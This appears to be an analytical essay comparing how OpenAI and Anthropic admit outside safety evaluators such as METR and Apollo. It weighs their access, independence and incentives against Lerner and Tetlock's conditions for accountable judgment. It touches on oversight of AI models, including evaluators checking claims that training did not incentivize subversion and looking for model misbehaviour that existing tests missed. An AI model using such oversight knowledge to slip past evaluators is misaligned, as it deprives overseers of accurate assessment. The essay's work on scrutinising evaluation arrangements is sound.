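Several AI safety researchers think that OpenAI's terms fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She adds that none can read Slack, where they could see what staff tell one another. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

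OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR had said that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had inside knowledge but also a grievance, because OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues in October. Korbak and one of the others, Mikita Balesni, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

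OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements on things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

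This is a fair defence of the programme but not of Altman's September promise, because employees do not usually need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators, but he concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not Altman's promise. OpenAI may well be meeting the accord, which asked for less.

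### Six conditions for better judgment

In this test of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, the people judging the risk are the companies' staff and the audience is the evaluators.

1. Staff know in advance that they will have to account for their judgment. Anthropic meets this condition for risk assessments it started after METR moved in. OpenAI meets it only in part. Apollo will test claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion", partly with records of training that has already taken place, and the people who ran that training now have a result to defend.
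2. Staff do not know the evaluators' views. Anthropic mostly fails this condition, because METR had published five reviews of its risk reports by early November. OpenAI's staff can also read METR's proposals, and Apollo has done research with the company before. It is unclear how much they know about the views of the other two.
3. The evaluators want an accurate answer. Both arrangements probably meet this condition, since evaluators who are often wrong will lose credibility. But little is known about how Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire are funded, so they may have reasons to please OpenAI.
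4. The evaluators care more about the method than about a particular result. METR meets this condition at Anthropic. It accepted the conclusion of the February report while criticising the survey behind it. At OpenAI, Transluce will examine how the company tests its models, but METR will look for misbehaviour that the existing tests missed, which is closer to judging results.
5. The evaluators are well informed. Anthropic largely meets this condition, apart from the design of its models. OpenAI's assessors have the expertise, but they see less, and OpenAI controls many of the conversations that could tell them where to look.
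6. Staff think the evaluators have a legitimate reason to ask. Both companies invited them in, which should help. How the staff feel is unknown. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders after the dismissals.

Anthropic does better than OpenAI on conditions 1, 4 and 5, and neither company does well on condition 2. This somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because it compares Anthropic's most generous agreement with all of OpenAI's. SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's permission to publish, has less freedom than Apollo.

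The test also applies findings from experiments on individuals to organisations, where one person may form a judgment and another defend it. An engineer might test a model more carefully because METR could question her, while the executive who approves the public summary feels no such pressure. Or the executive might word the summary more carefully without any change to the tests.

Even if evaluators don't make company staff think more carefully, they can find slanted estimates in internal records and run new tests that uncover mistaken beliefs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will have the tools and computing power for independent testing, but only on agreed claims and selected models.

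Messages written before anyone expected an evaluator to read them are unusually good evidence of what staff thought. But once staff know that METR may read their messages, some may stop putting their doubts in writing. OpenAI may have kept assessors out of Slack for this reason, though it could equally have been worried about leaks or embarrassment.

Evaluators with full access still need time to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer because they will spend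 most of their time keeping up with its documents. But a small team could check a random sample of claims without warning, much as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

### When evaluators stay for years

Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Banks cannot choose their regulators, and, according to Krell, bank examiners rotate. METR's staff could be at Anthropic for a long time, which might make their views predictable or their judgment dependent on the company.

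METR's objections are already becoming predictable, which is partly useful. METR asked for larger surveys with finer answer options, and if Anthropic's staff now design better surveys because they expect METR to ask, the assessments will improve. But staff may also prepare good answers to METR's usual objections and neglect the questions it rarely asks. This would be harder if Anthropic admitted several organisations with different interests, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends and OpenAI has done. Even then, if each organisation has its own narrow task, staff can still prepare for each one's usual objections separately.

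METR is unlikely to depend on Anthropic for money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can't give it access to unreleased models. A reader who commented on METR's account of the pilot thought METR needed the companies more than they needed METR. That was probably true in the spring, but by October both companies had publicly promised to admit evaluators, and either would have been embarrassed to throw them out.

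In November, METR found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, which is evidence that a year of contact had not made METR unwilling to criticise the company. Readers still can't see what METR decided to leave out. Sharing an office may also affect people in ways that written reviews do not. In the E-Settle experiment, a few minutes of friendly conversation did not significantly increase agents' bias towards their clients, but that is only weak evidence of how months of lunches with the same colleagues would affect an evaluator.

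One of Anthropic's security measures could make any drift harder to notice. According to Clubic, the embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means that fewer colleagues know enough about the team's work to warn it if it becomes too sympathetic to the company.

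Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is different. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might sell to it one day. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

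Rotating evaluators would not be enough to solve these problems. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from falsifying readings. Rotation also wastes knowledge that takes months to acquire, and few organisations could replace METR. Anthropic could occasionally give a second team the same access and the same question, and ask for its answer before it sees METR's. If the second team were consistently more worried than METR, METR's long contact with Anthropic would be one possible reason.
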